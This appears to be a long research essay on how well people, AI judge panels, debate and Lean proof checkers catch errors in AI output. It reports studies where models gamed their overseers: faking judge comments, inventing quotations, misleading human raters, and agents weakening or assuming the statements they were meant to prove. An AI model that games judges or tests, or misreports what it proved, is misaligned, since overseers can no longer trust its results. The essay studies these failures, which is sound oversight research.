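Two studies of everyday work covered many more AI outputs but did not check whether the outputs were correct. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded 962 exchanges with AI. The students rated 82.2% of the outputs perfect and 17.3% slightly flawed, and reported major errors in only five.

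The 82.2% could mean that the AI did well or that the students missed many flaws. Students also had a reason to choose the top rating, because those who chose a lower one had to describe what they had done about the problem. The course concentrated on requirements and design and involved little conventional programming. In 74.4% of the 172 cases where students reported stepping in, the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too generic. Only 16.9% involved an error of fact, logic, technique or format.

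Students' confidence in their own evaluation was 0.43 points lower on a five-point scale when they saw minor flaws in an output than when they rated one perfect. This comparison includes only the 25 students who gave both ratings. If the pattern is general, students are most confident in their evaluation when they have seen nothing wrong, which includes every time they missed all the flaws.

In summer 2025, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty surveyed researchers who write their own code, mostly at American universities (*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 2026). Each respondent described one task they had used AI for and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. Of the 506 who gave usable accounts, 52.8% said they had run the code, 2.8% mentioned automated tests and 2.0% mentioned a check by another person.

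Respondents with more programming experience were more confident that they could have done the task alone, but about as confident in the AI as everyone else. The trend lines suggest that people with less than about four years' experience tend to trust the AI more than themselves, and those with more experience tend to trust themselves more. The survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that anyone lost trust in AI as they gained experience. Respondents also described only tasks they had chosen to use AI for, which probably excluded many tasks they didn't trust it with.

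More experienced respondents were slightly more confident in their evaluation of the AI's output, but they didn't report noticeably different checks. Across all respondents, confidence in the evaluation had no clear relationship with the kind or number of checks they reported. It correlated more with their confidence in the AI (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). Some people may therefore feel sure about code mainly because they trust the tool that wrote it. Others may have left checks out of their short descriptions.

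### Remedies

Running the code is the most common check, but it can give false reassurance. One of Perry's participants asked the AI for code that signs a message, wrote tests for it and submitted it once it passed. The code produced signatures but wasn't secure, and the tests only checked whether it worked.

The same can happen in research. Suppose a biologist asks an AI to combine a list of patients with their laboratory results and calculate an average. Three patients have results of 4, 6 and 10, but the third appears twice because the laboratory repeated the test and got 10 again. The average per patient is 6.7, but the AI's code counts the third patient twice and gives 7.5. The code runs without an error, and in a file of 3,000 patients the result would not look odd.

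Some of O'Brien's respondents avoided this problem by running the code on a tiny made-up dataset whose answer they already knew. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this test provides evidence from outside the exchange with the AI, whereas asking the same AI to explain its code does not. The biologist would still have to think to include a patient with a repeated test.

Plain-language explanations did not help the programmers in Kaufman's experiment overall, although the researchers had expected them to. Programmers were least accurate, at 54.3%, when the explanation left out a condition in the assertion. They were significantly less accurate with these incomplete explanations than with exact ones, but the difference from the 62.7% accuracy without any explanation may be due to chance. Incomplete explanations also raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation.

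The layout of an explanation may affect which flaws people notice. In a second survey, Virk and Liu divided the AI's descriptions into clear steps, and eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. On four other tasks, however, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, usually ones unrelated to the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives may have made people think harder, but the groups were too small to be sure.

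People's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to its value. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers rated AI-written versions of Python's error messages as easier to read and less demanding than the originals, but these ratings did not match the objective results.

As another remedy, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking reviewers to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, and to name the failure they expect before they see a test result. It cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants. According to O'Brien and colleagues, making people engage with a task first reduced over-reliance but took more effort. That experiment concerned AI-assisted decisions in general, and there seems to be no published test with code reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that experienced reviewers might learn to type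 meaningless text to get past the question.

Over-reliance on AI also depends on which question reviewers are asked. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. A prompt about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, but participants thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful.

Committing to an answer first works best for people who can produce a reasonable one. The bakery owner would probably have written that she could give 90 days' notice and leave. Seeing the same answer in the AI's short analysis might then have made her even more confident.

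### What experience changes

These studies give little support for treating years of experience as a measure of skill. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants searched programs for small errors that the researchers had inserted. They found more errors, and found them faster, in code they had written themselves than in code they had produced with an AI. They did worst on code they had never seen. Participants with greater coding proficiency did better, while those with more professional experience did slightly worse.

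| Study | Reviewer's background | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* | Coding proficiency | Better at finding errors |
| *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* | Years of professional experience | Slightly worse at finding errors |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Experience, Python skill, practice with assertions | No detectable effect on accuracy |
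| O'Brien and colleagues | Years of programming | More confidence, but similar checks |
| Perry and colleagues | A course in security | More secure code, by a narrow statistical margin |

The result for security courses suggests that reviewers benefit from knowing how a particular kind of code goes wrong. On the task of adding a student's name to a database, people without security experience directly copied 25.3% of the AI's outputs, compared with 6.7% for people with it. Someone who has studied security would know that an attacker can enter commands in place of a name, but a person could program for years without learning this.

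In Kaufman's study, general programming ability was not enough to judge the assertions reliably. Programming skill may still help, but all the participants could program, and most had between one and ten years' experience, so the study couldn't compare them with people who had never written code.

None of these studies establishes whether experts are better than novices at recognizing when they are wrong. To find out, researchers would have to give specialists and less qualified reviewers the same flawed work and ask both for their confidence as a percentage. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found no significant relationship between participants' self-rated Python proficiency and their calibration, but the margin of error only just included zero. A company that lets senior developers decide when they need a security specialist is therefore relying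 on an unproven ability to recognize the limits of their own knowledge.

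## Do errors shared by judges and AI assistants get caught?

A reviewer who can't tell which of her verdicts to doubt could have other people or AI systems check the same work. This helps less if they miss the same errors she does.

Suppose the hospital runs its dosing protocols past three AI critics, each of which misses 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all three miss a given one is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that 5% of errors are of a kind that every critic misses, such as those caused by misleading creatinine levels in frail patients, and that each critic independently misses 20% of the rest. The share of errors that gets through is then

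0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2³ ≈ 5.8%.

| Who checks | Errors left if all misses are independent | Errors left if every critic misses the same 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One critic | 20% | 24% |
| Three critics | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Ten critics | 0.00001% | 5.0% |
| Three critics and a reviewer who misses half of each kind | 0.4% | 2.9% |

Adding seven more critics removes less than one more error in a hundred. The reviewer in the last row is much less thorough than any of the critics, but she halves the number of errors left because she notices some that they never do. A pharmacist who finds fewer errors than an AI model may therefore still be worth employing. The best model in the FindTheFlaws tests found far more medical errors than one clinician did, but a hospital that used both would most need to know how many of the errors the clinician found were missed by the model.

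### What a panel of AI judges is worth

Goel and colleagues gave a 2025 paper the title *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Several studies from 2026 measure how far AI judges make the same mistakes. If K judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, the panel provides as much evidence as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges.

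*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges built on open-weight models were together worth only 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth fewer than five independent judges.

Judges from different model families, with different styles of prompt, still shared errors. The average error correlation between different models was 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them. Adding the second of those two judges helped about a tenth as much as adding an independent judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the judges received the same prompt.

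When judges share errors, combining them can add little accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models, the best panel of three judged 89.61% of answers correctly, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. Groups of models that debated each other never did better than their strongest member. A panel of models with different weaknesses might do better, but to choose one, developers would need to know which cases each model gets wrong, and they don't have that information for new work.

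*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that established methods of combining AI judges' verdicts could not make up for the accuracy lost to correlated errors. AI judges also tend to favour their own output. According to *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, newer methods correct such biases by comparing many AI verdicts with a few high-quality labels, so somebody still has to supply those labels.

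Some of the measured correlation may come from wrong labels. If the label on a question is wrong, every judge who answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Labels can also hide shared errors when they come from the people being tested. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three people evaluated the work of AI agents, and each pair disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of their verdicts. A majority vote reduced the error rate to 6.01%, measured against the consensus that the same three people reached after discussing their verdicts. A mistake that all three made and never noticed would therefore have counted as a right answer.

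### How style moves human verdicts

Human judges may share errors because the same tricks of presentation work on many of them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had blamed. The AIs could interpret the facts as they liked but not invent any. The judges read only the debate.

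The researchers then had an AI rewrite one side's arguments in one of four manipulative styles: framing everything around the facts given at the start, repeating a logical fallacy, using professional-sounding jargon, or using more words than necessary. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the manipulative style (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated shift for each style ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant, since only about 75 people judged each style. The longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so favouring them was not purely a bias.

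| Side with the manipulative style | Judges | Chose the side that spoke first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| The side that spoke first | 148 | 66.9% |
| The side that spoke second | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half the difference between the last two rows. The top row shows that the side that spoke first did slightly better without any manipulation than with it. This may be chance, because few people judged the unaltered debates, but the evidence that these styles helped is clearer for the second speaker than for the first.

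Judges were right only about 51% of the time, whether or not a debate contained a manipulation. They could hardly tell from the debates who was guilty, so style could influence them more. A judge who could work out the answer might be harder to sway.

Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story kept the same speaking order throughout, and each order was used for only two stories. The difference may just be due to one pair of stories being harder than the other.

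Judges were not good at noticing the manipulation. They reported biased arguments in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the unaltered ones, and only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate could say which side was biased. Judges who identified the biased side chose it less often than those who did not (48% compared with 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit. Judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

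AI judges may have some of the same weaknesses. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if the new style changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models and moved none of them the other way. This selection may make the 8.6 points larger than the effect of an average manipulation. Arguments chosen for their effect on AI judges moved people in the same direction. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, three AI models acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. Their judgments varied less at random than those of human jurors but showed the same psychological biases. A panel of such models would agree more often than a human jury but would not necessarily be right more often.

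### Why a jury can magnify a shared bias

In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than one judge. Juries have since been proposed as a remedy for "judge hacking", in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors. In June, Voudouris, Witte and Akata published *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, a call for solutions. Liu and colleagues cite it among work on the benefits and vulnerabilities of juries.

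Voting cancels errors that differ from juror to juror, but it can magnify an error they share. Suppose each juror picks the true side 60% of the time, and a manipulative style on the false side lowers this by 8.6 points to 51.4%. If the jurors otherwise vote independently, the style reduces the accuracy of the majority vote more as the jury gets larger.

| | Without the manipulation | With it | Loss |
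| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 60.0% | 51.4% | 8.6 points |
| Jury of three | 64.8% | 52.1% | 12.7 points |
| Jury of eleven | 75.3% | 53.8% | about 22 points |

The larger jury is still slightly more accurate than one judge, but the manipulation has removed nearly all the benefit of adding ten people. If it had pushed each juror's accuracy below 50%, every extra juror would have made the verdict less accurate. Something similar happened in the juries that Carro and colleagues assembled from people who mostly began with a false belief.

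A jury of people with different weaknesses would be safer. If jargon impresses some jurors and annoys others, its effects partly cancel. But a debater that trains against the whole jury will do best by finding a tactic that persuades most jurors.

### Training against a fallible judge

A shared error is more dangerous in training than in a single review, because an AI that produces thousands of answers has many chances to find whatever the judge wrongly rewards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what developers would have to show before trusting an AI trained in this way. It focuses mainly on systematic errors. If a model imitates human judges, developers would need to limit systematic error in both the people's judgements and the model's imitation of them. How low these errors must be is an open question, and the sketch lists good human judgements as likely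 to be one of the hardest things to obtain.

In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that models trained on human ratings became more convincing without becoming more correct. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* whether an opponent would help. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. Reward hacking is when a model raises its score without doing the task better.

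The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It could solve about two thirds of the problems, slightly more than the larger model could at first, but the larger model soon overtook it. The researchers never gave the judge the correct answers and used them only to measure the results.

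In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, a copy of the model acted as a critic and wrote a short reply to the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, its writer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model trained in both roles. A third version rewarded correct answers directly, as an approximate upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

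| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, but this was only about two percentage points. More importantly, after accuracy peaked with the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak and the judge's performance held up for much longer. A developer without correct answers would see only the rising reward and not know when to stop training.

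The model trained without a critic learned some crude tricks. It wrote comments in the judge's or the critic's name, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

### What the critic learned

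The critic found real gaps in solutions, such as skipped steps and unsupported claims, but it also learned to flag harmless ambiguities in the questions. One prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but late in training the critic rarely did so, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

In early experiments without a limit on the length of its replies, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues therefore think that training with debate will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. Their limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

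The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written answer to fewer than fifty words, which gave the critic more opportunity to cheat. When there was only one reply, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that its writer had misread the question. Letting the writer respond to the critic made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge and one reply. Some of the arguments became worse, as the writer began using capital letters and accusations, but debate still improved the solutions and the verdicts.

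Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, also with mathematics and a weaker AI judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. They point out that the model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning. That may explain the different results, but nobody has isolated the cause.

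Why debate helped in the DeepMind experiment is also unclear. The debate model trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained it to write solutions. Slower learning could have delayed the reward hacking. But adding a critic that did not train alongside the writer worked no better than using the judge alone, so the critic's own training seems to have mattered.

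A post on image classification, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, reports a similar benefit. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the AI grew more capable, while debate did not. But debate barely outperformed a combination of the judge's verdicts on random parts of the image. The post concludes that the opponent mostly restrained reward hacking and did little to help the judge work out difficult answers. When the judge was also trained, debate did about as well as consultancy.

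Even an honest critic may fail to correct the judge. Kenton's team found that a critic trained with the correct answers could learn to identify wrong solutions accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the fixed judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. Earlier, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examined twelve debates about logic problems in which an AI judge had reached the wrong verdict. In eleven of them, the judge's own faulty logic caused the mistake, often after the losing debater had correctly named the flaw.

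All of these training experiments used tasks with definite answers, and the mathematics score covered only the final answer, so a solution with bad reasoning could still be marked correct. The DeepMind study also used closely related models as judge and debaters, which differs from a person supervising an AI. In a post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that should write maintainable code as well as pass its tests. When a quality like maintainability has no agreed answer to check against, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

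### Which errors an expert would notice

Some of the tricks that fooled these judges would not fool an attentive layperson. Anyone would be suspicious of a fake judge's comment inside a solution, and could check an invented quotation against the text. Experts would be no better at catching these tricks, and paying them to read every answer would be slow when a simple program might flag the same faults.

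Judging a skipped step in a proof, by contrast, takes domain knowledge. Mathematicians often leave out routine steps, so a reader has to know whether a particular omission is harmless or hides the point where the argument fails. A reader without that knowledge may accept every gap or, after reading the critic's comments, object to all of them. Noticing the creatinine trap also takes domain knowledge.

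One of the detective stories gives a small example of knowing what to look for. A diamond necklace disappears from an apartment with thick carpets. One suspect wore pointed heels that leave marks, and the other wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. But relying on physical evidence doesn't always help. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who did so were right slightly less often than the rest. Judges who cited such evidence also sided with the manipulated argument 69% of the time.

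Expert knowledge can also be hard to convey in a debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* acknowledges that people may know some truths only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. A pharmacist might distrust a dose at a glance but struggle to justify her suspicion in small logical steps. She could stop the protocol, but an AI with the same suspicion might lose the debate.

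Expertise offers less protection against biases that affect people in general. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that even trained court judges give too much weight to the first figure or account they hear, make errors in statistics, and think past events were more predictable than they were. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda attributes systematic error in human supervision partly to limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, which training in a subject such as pharmacology wouldn't obviously correct.

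Jargon probably affects experts less than laypeople, since a pharmacist can see when a technical term adds nothing. Length may be more of a problem for both. An expert with ten protocols to review might take a long, orderly justification as a sign of care, just as the baker took a short one as a sign of clarity.

In the detective experiment, experience gave no reliable protection. People who said they were familiar with a particular manipulation chose the manipulated side as often as those who didn't know it. People who said they were very familiar with detective stories named the culprit 42% of the time, compared with 58% for everyone else, though this was one of several comparisons and only just reached statistical significance. Participants described their own experience, and enjoying mysteries is not professional training, so the result is weak evidence of how a pharmacist would judge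 a debate about gentamicin.

Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before they decide. In courts, similar checklists have reduced variation between judges' decisions. Separate assessments would help with errors that differ between judges, but judges can also become more consistent by all making the same mistake. Researchers would need cases with known answers to find out which had happened.

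The same method could measure how much expertise protects judges against persuasion. Pharmacists and laypeople would judge the same debates about drug doses, with the manipulative style sometimes arguing for the correct answer and sometimes for the wrong one. Pharmacists would presumably be right more often. But if the style swayed them as much as it swayed laypeople, replacing lay judges with pharmacists would make the ratings more accurate but still reward an AI for using that style.

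## Can proof checkers and tests replace the expert?

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written as code and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic or from results it has already checked. Jargon, length and a confident tone therefore have no effect on it. If AI systems delivered their work as proofs of this kind, supervisors would not have to follow the argument, trust its author or know the field well enough to notice a gap.

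Much of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An AI can produce the steps of a proof by any method, but a small program inside Lean, the kernel, has to verify each one. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026), an introduction to Lean for control engineers, explains that people who use an AI-written proof therefore don't need to trust the AI. They do need to trust the kernel, which many people have examined, and to check that the formal statement expresses the claim they care about.

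### A theorem in three lines

The first example in that introduction is the claim that if a number ρ is less than 1, then 1 − ρ is greater than 0. One way to state and prove it in Lean is:

```
example (ρ : ℝ) (h : ρ < 1) : 0 < 1 - ρ := by
  rw [sub_pos]
  exact h
```

The first line states that if a real number ρ is less than 1, then 0 < 1 − ρ, and it names the assumption ρ < 1 h. The second line uses sub_pos, a theorem from Lean's shared library, Mathlib, to turn the claim into ρ < 1. The theorem states that 0 < a − b exactly when b < a. The third line uses h to prove the new claim, and Lean then reports that no goals are left.

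Without the second line, Lean would reject the proof. A person would find the missing step too obvious to mention, but the assumption and the claim are different statements, and the proof must justify the step from one to the other. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of any proof, but Lean then prints a warning. Lean can also list every axiom a theorem depends on. A supervisor who knows no mathematics can look for the warning and compare the list with the three standard axioms.

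The same procedure works for proofs that nobody could read. Nikhil Garg's *EconCSLib* (2026) presents a library of nearly a million lines of AI-written Lean, which covers 20 research papers on economics and computation in full and four in part. The proofs for one paper can run to more than 100,000 lines. Translating a paper's claims and proofs into Lean uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month AI subscription.

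Lean can also expose mistakes that experts have overlooked. Mejari and colleagues formalized a lemma from a classic 1999 textbook on system identification, the study of how to build models of systems from measured data. The textbook proof swaps the order of two infinite sums without comment, but Lean required a justification. The swap is always valid if the noise in the data is bounded. Under the book's usual assumptions, it is valid only with probability 1, although the lemma's wording suggests that it is valid for every possible sequence of noise. The correction is small, but an expert could easily have missed it.

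### True for the wrong reason

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the bakery owner has an AI write an ordering program and asks for a proof that it never promises more loaves than she has baked. The AI writes the requirement as

baked − promised ≥ 0

and declares both quantities to be natural numbers, which are the whole numbers from zero upwards. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 30 − 40 is 0. The requirement therefore holds for every possible pair of numbers, including 30 loaves baked and 40 promised. Lean accepts a one-line proof of it, and the program can still oversell. The AI should have written promised ≤ baked.

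Lean has this rule because its functions must return a value for every input. Division by zero also gives zero, which sometimes exposes a missing assumption. In another of Mejari and colleagues' examples, an engineer estimates an unknown number θ by dividing a measurement, φθ, by a known input, φ. If φ is zero, Lean calculates the estimate as zero whatever θ is, so the claim that the estimate equals θ is false, and Lean won't accept it until somebody adds the assumption that φ is not zero. In the bakery example, Lean's rule made the claim true, so nobody had a reason to look again.

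An impossible assumption has the same effect, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about repeating sequences. Its formal version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period, but the definition of a period included a trivial case, so no sequence could satisfy the assumption. The theorem therefore had a trivial proof.

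The problem came from CombiBench, one of five collections of Lean problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of the collections, about 10,000 problems in all, which produced 4,833 findings. In 398 cases, the checks proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding numbers for which the supposed theorem was false. These figures do not give an error rate, because the versions overlap and some of the other findings are false alarms.

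Such checks also miss some faults. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal, but the formal version left out the second task. A program that looks for suspicious subtractions won't detect the omission.

Occasionally the fault is in the software around the kernel. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a search command could report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem. At least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI model trained to write Lean, contained this fault. Lean's developers have since fixed it, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect models trained by reinforcement learning to find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

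### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The result is that a smooth flow can stop being smooth after a finite time. OpenAI published a conventional written proof and a Lean formalization.

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (October 2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen object that Lean checked a different argument from the one in the written proof, so the check is no evidence for the written proof. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

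One discrepancy concerns Lemma 8.6 of the written proof, which bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control the solution and its first m derivatives, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the function on the other side of the equation. The Lean version uses m + 5, so it proves a weaker result than the lemma claims. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms, one for each frequency k. The terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ in the written proof and like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ in Lean, which requires the extra derivative.

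The other discrepancy is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The written bound depends on one measure of the velocity, but the Lean bound also depends on how steeply the velocity changes, and it is proved differently. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

They found these discrepancies with the help of the model GPT-6 Astra Ultra. They told it which lemma and which bound worried them, and in each case it described the mismatch after about three minutes. They then checked its answers by hand, a process they call delicate and very time-consuming. The AI saved work, but specialists told it where to look and had to confirm what it found.

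Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore both discrepancies, as long as the final statement is right, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in another paper has no machine-checked proof of it.

Bastounis and colleagues also show that an AI can correct a wrong proof while translating it into Lean. They gave it a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the AI used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A student who attached the Lean file to the original proof would appear to have a machine-checked argument, even though the original argument is false.

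### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bastounis and colleagues summarise theorems in the same paper by saying that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. In their example, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which some polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement only makes sense if n exists.

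For the equation x + y = n, this number does not exist, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. An AI might still translate the definition using Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set. This function returns 0 when the set is empty, so r becomes 1, both sides of the identity equal 4, and Lean accepts a statement about a number that does not exist.

The first theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every such polynomial with at least nine unknowns whether n exists. This remains true even if the algorithm can look up whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can always determine by itself. The second theorem extends the result to more complicated definitions at every higher level of difficulty. Therefore, no translator can respond to every text with either a faithful translation or a correct refusal.

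These results concern the worst case and are little guide to how often AI mistranslates ordinary lemmas. They rule out a perfect automatic translator, but not one that sometimes answers "I don't know" or that writes "if n exists" into the formal statement and leaves the question open. The limit applies to every algorithm, and nothing in the proof suggests that a human expert could get around it, so the theorems are not an argument for replacing an AI translator with a mathematician.

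### Which of OpenAI's results have formal proofs

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and acknowledges that proofs without a formal check may contain errors.

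About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A proof checker would catch a sign error if somebody formalized the argument exactly as written. But an AI translator might correct the sign in Lean and leave it wrong in the manuscript, as one did with the factorization.

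People are probably more likely to notice a wrong formal statement when the problem is famous. The release includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an open problem in theoretical computer science. Many researchers know the conjecture and would be keen to check a Lean version, whereas an obscure result may have only a handful of qualified readers.

Formal proofs have already replaced some expert review. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and wrote that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". By August, the company could report in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model had formalized all ten of the released arguments.

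Experts still criticized two of the most exciting August results, telling Scientific American that both used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Lean does not check where an idea came from or whether anyone has already published it. OpenAI's independent advisory group of mathematicians recommends formal proofs wherever possible but says people still have to understand the results and verify them together, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

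### Who catches a wrong statement

If an AI translates the statements, another AI could check the translation. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, other AIs did most of the checking of whether the translations were faithful. Lean users soon found serious errors. One examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find one formalized statement without a fatal error. Another looked at the algebraic geometry folder and reported that the project had proved only what was already in Mathlib.

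A library for statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model trained on a sample will perform on new data, came closer to success. For *AI4SLT* (2026), Zhang, Lee and Liu supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about 500 hours while it wrote some 30,000 lines of Lean. Three false statements remained after several rounds of the AI's own review. One claimed that the area under a curve was at most the area of a rectangle, even though the curve could rise above the top of the rectangle.

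The AI never proved any of the three false statements. It kept reporting unfinished proofs and suggesting more and more drastic reorganisations, until a person constructed counterexamples. The kernel worked correctly and accepted no proof of a false statement, but the AI treated its failures as a problem with the proof rather than the claim. Zhang, Lee and Liu now recommend rechecking the statement whenever a proof stays unfinished for long, and having a person review every target statement before the AI starts work.

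An AI can also get past a difficult proof by changing what it has to prove. Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, had agents formalize results about numerical methods. Without explicit instructions, Claude sometimes listed an inequality it was supposed to prove as an assumption. The researchers then told the agents that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem", where "sorry" marks a missing proof. This helped, but OpenAI's agent Codex later replaced a theorem about functions of several variables with the easier version for one variable. After a reminder, it restored the full statement and left the proof open. Aristotle, a specialised mathematics system, then completed the proof.

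Other changes were less convenient for the AI and probably not shortcuts. One theorem concerned matrices of real numbers. Claude first stated it for a more abstract kind of object and then, after a correction, for matrices of complex numbers, because Mathlib defines some of the necessary concepts that way. Claude matched the original theorem only after the researchers objected again.

Results improved most when experts wrote down in advance which objects, assumptions and relations they meant. Tekriwal and colleagues conclude that the agents are good at proving things once the structure is fixed, but that auditing the formal statements "still rests on human experts".

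### Programs with proofs

Lean can check programs as well as theorems. A programmer writes a specification, such as "the output list is in order and contains the same items as the input", and a proof shows that the program satisfies it for every input. Even a short specification is easy to get wrong. If this one required only that the list be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

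*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined how often this happens in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks. Each task has an English description and a reference specification written by a person. An AI must write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must then write the program and prove that the program satisfies the reference.

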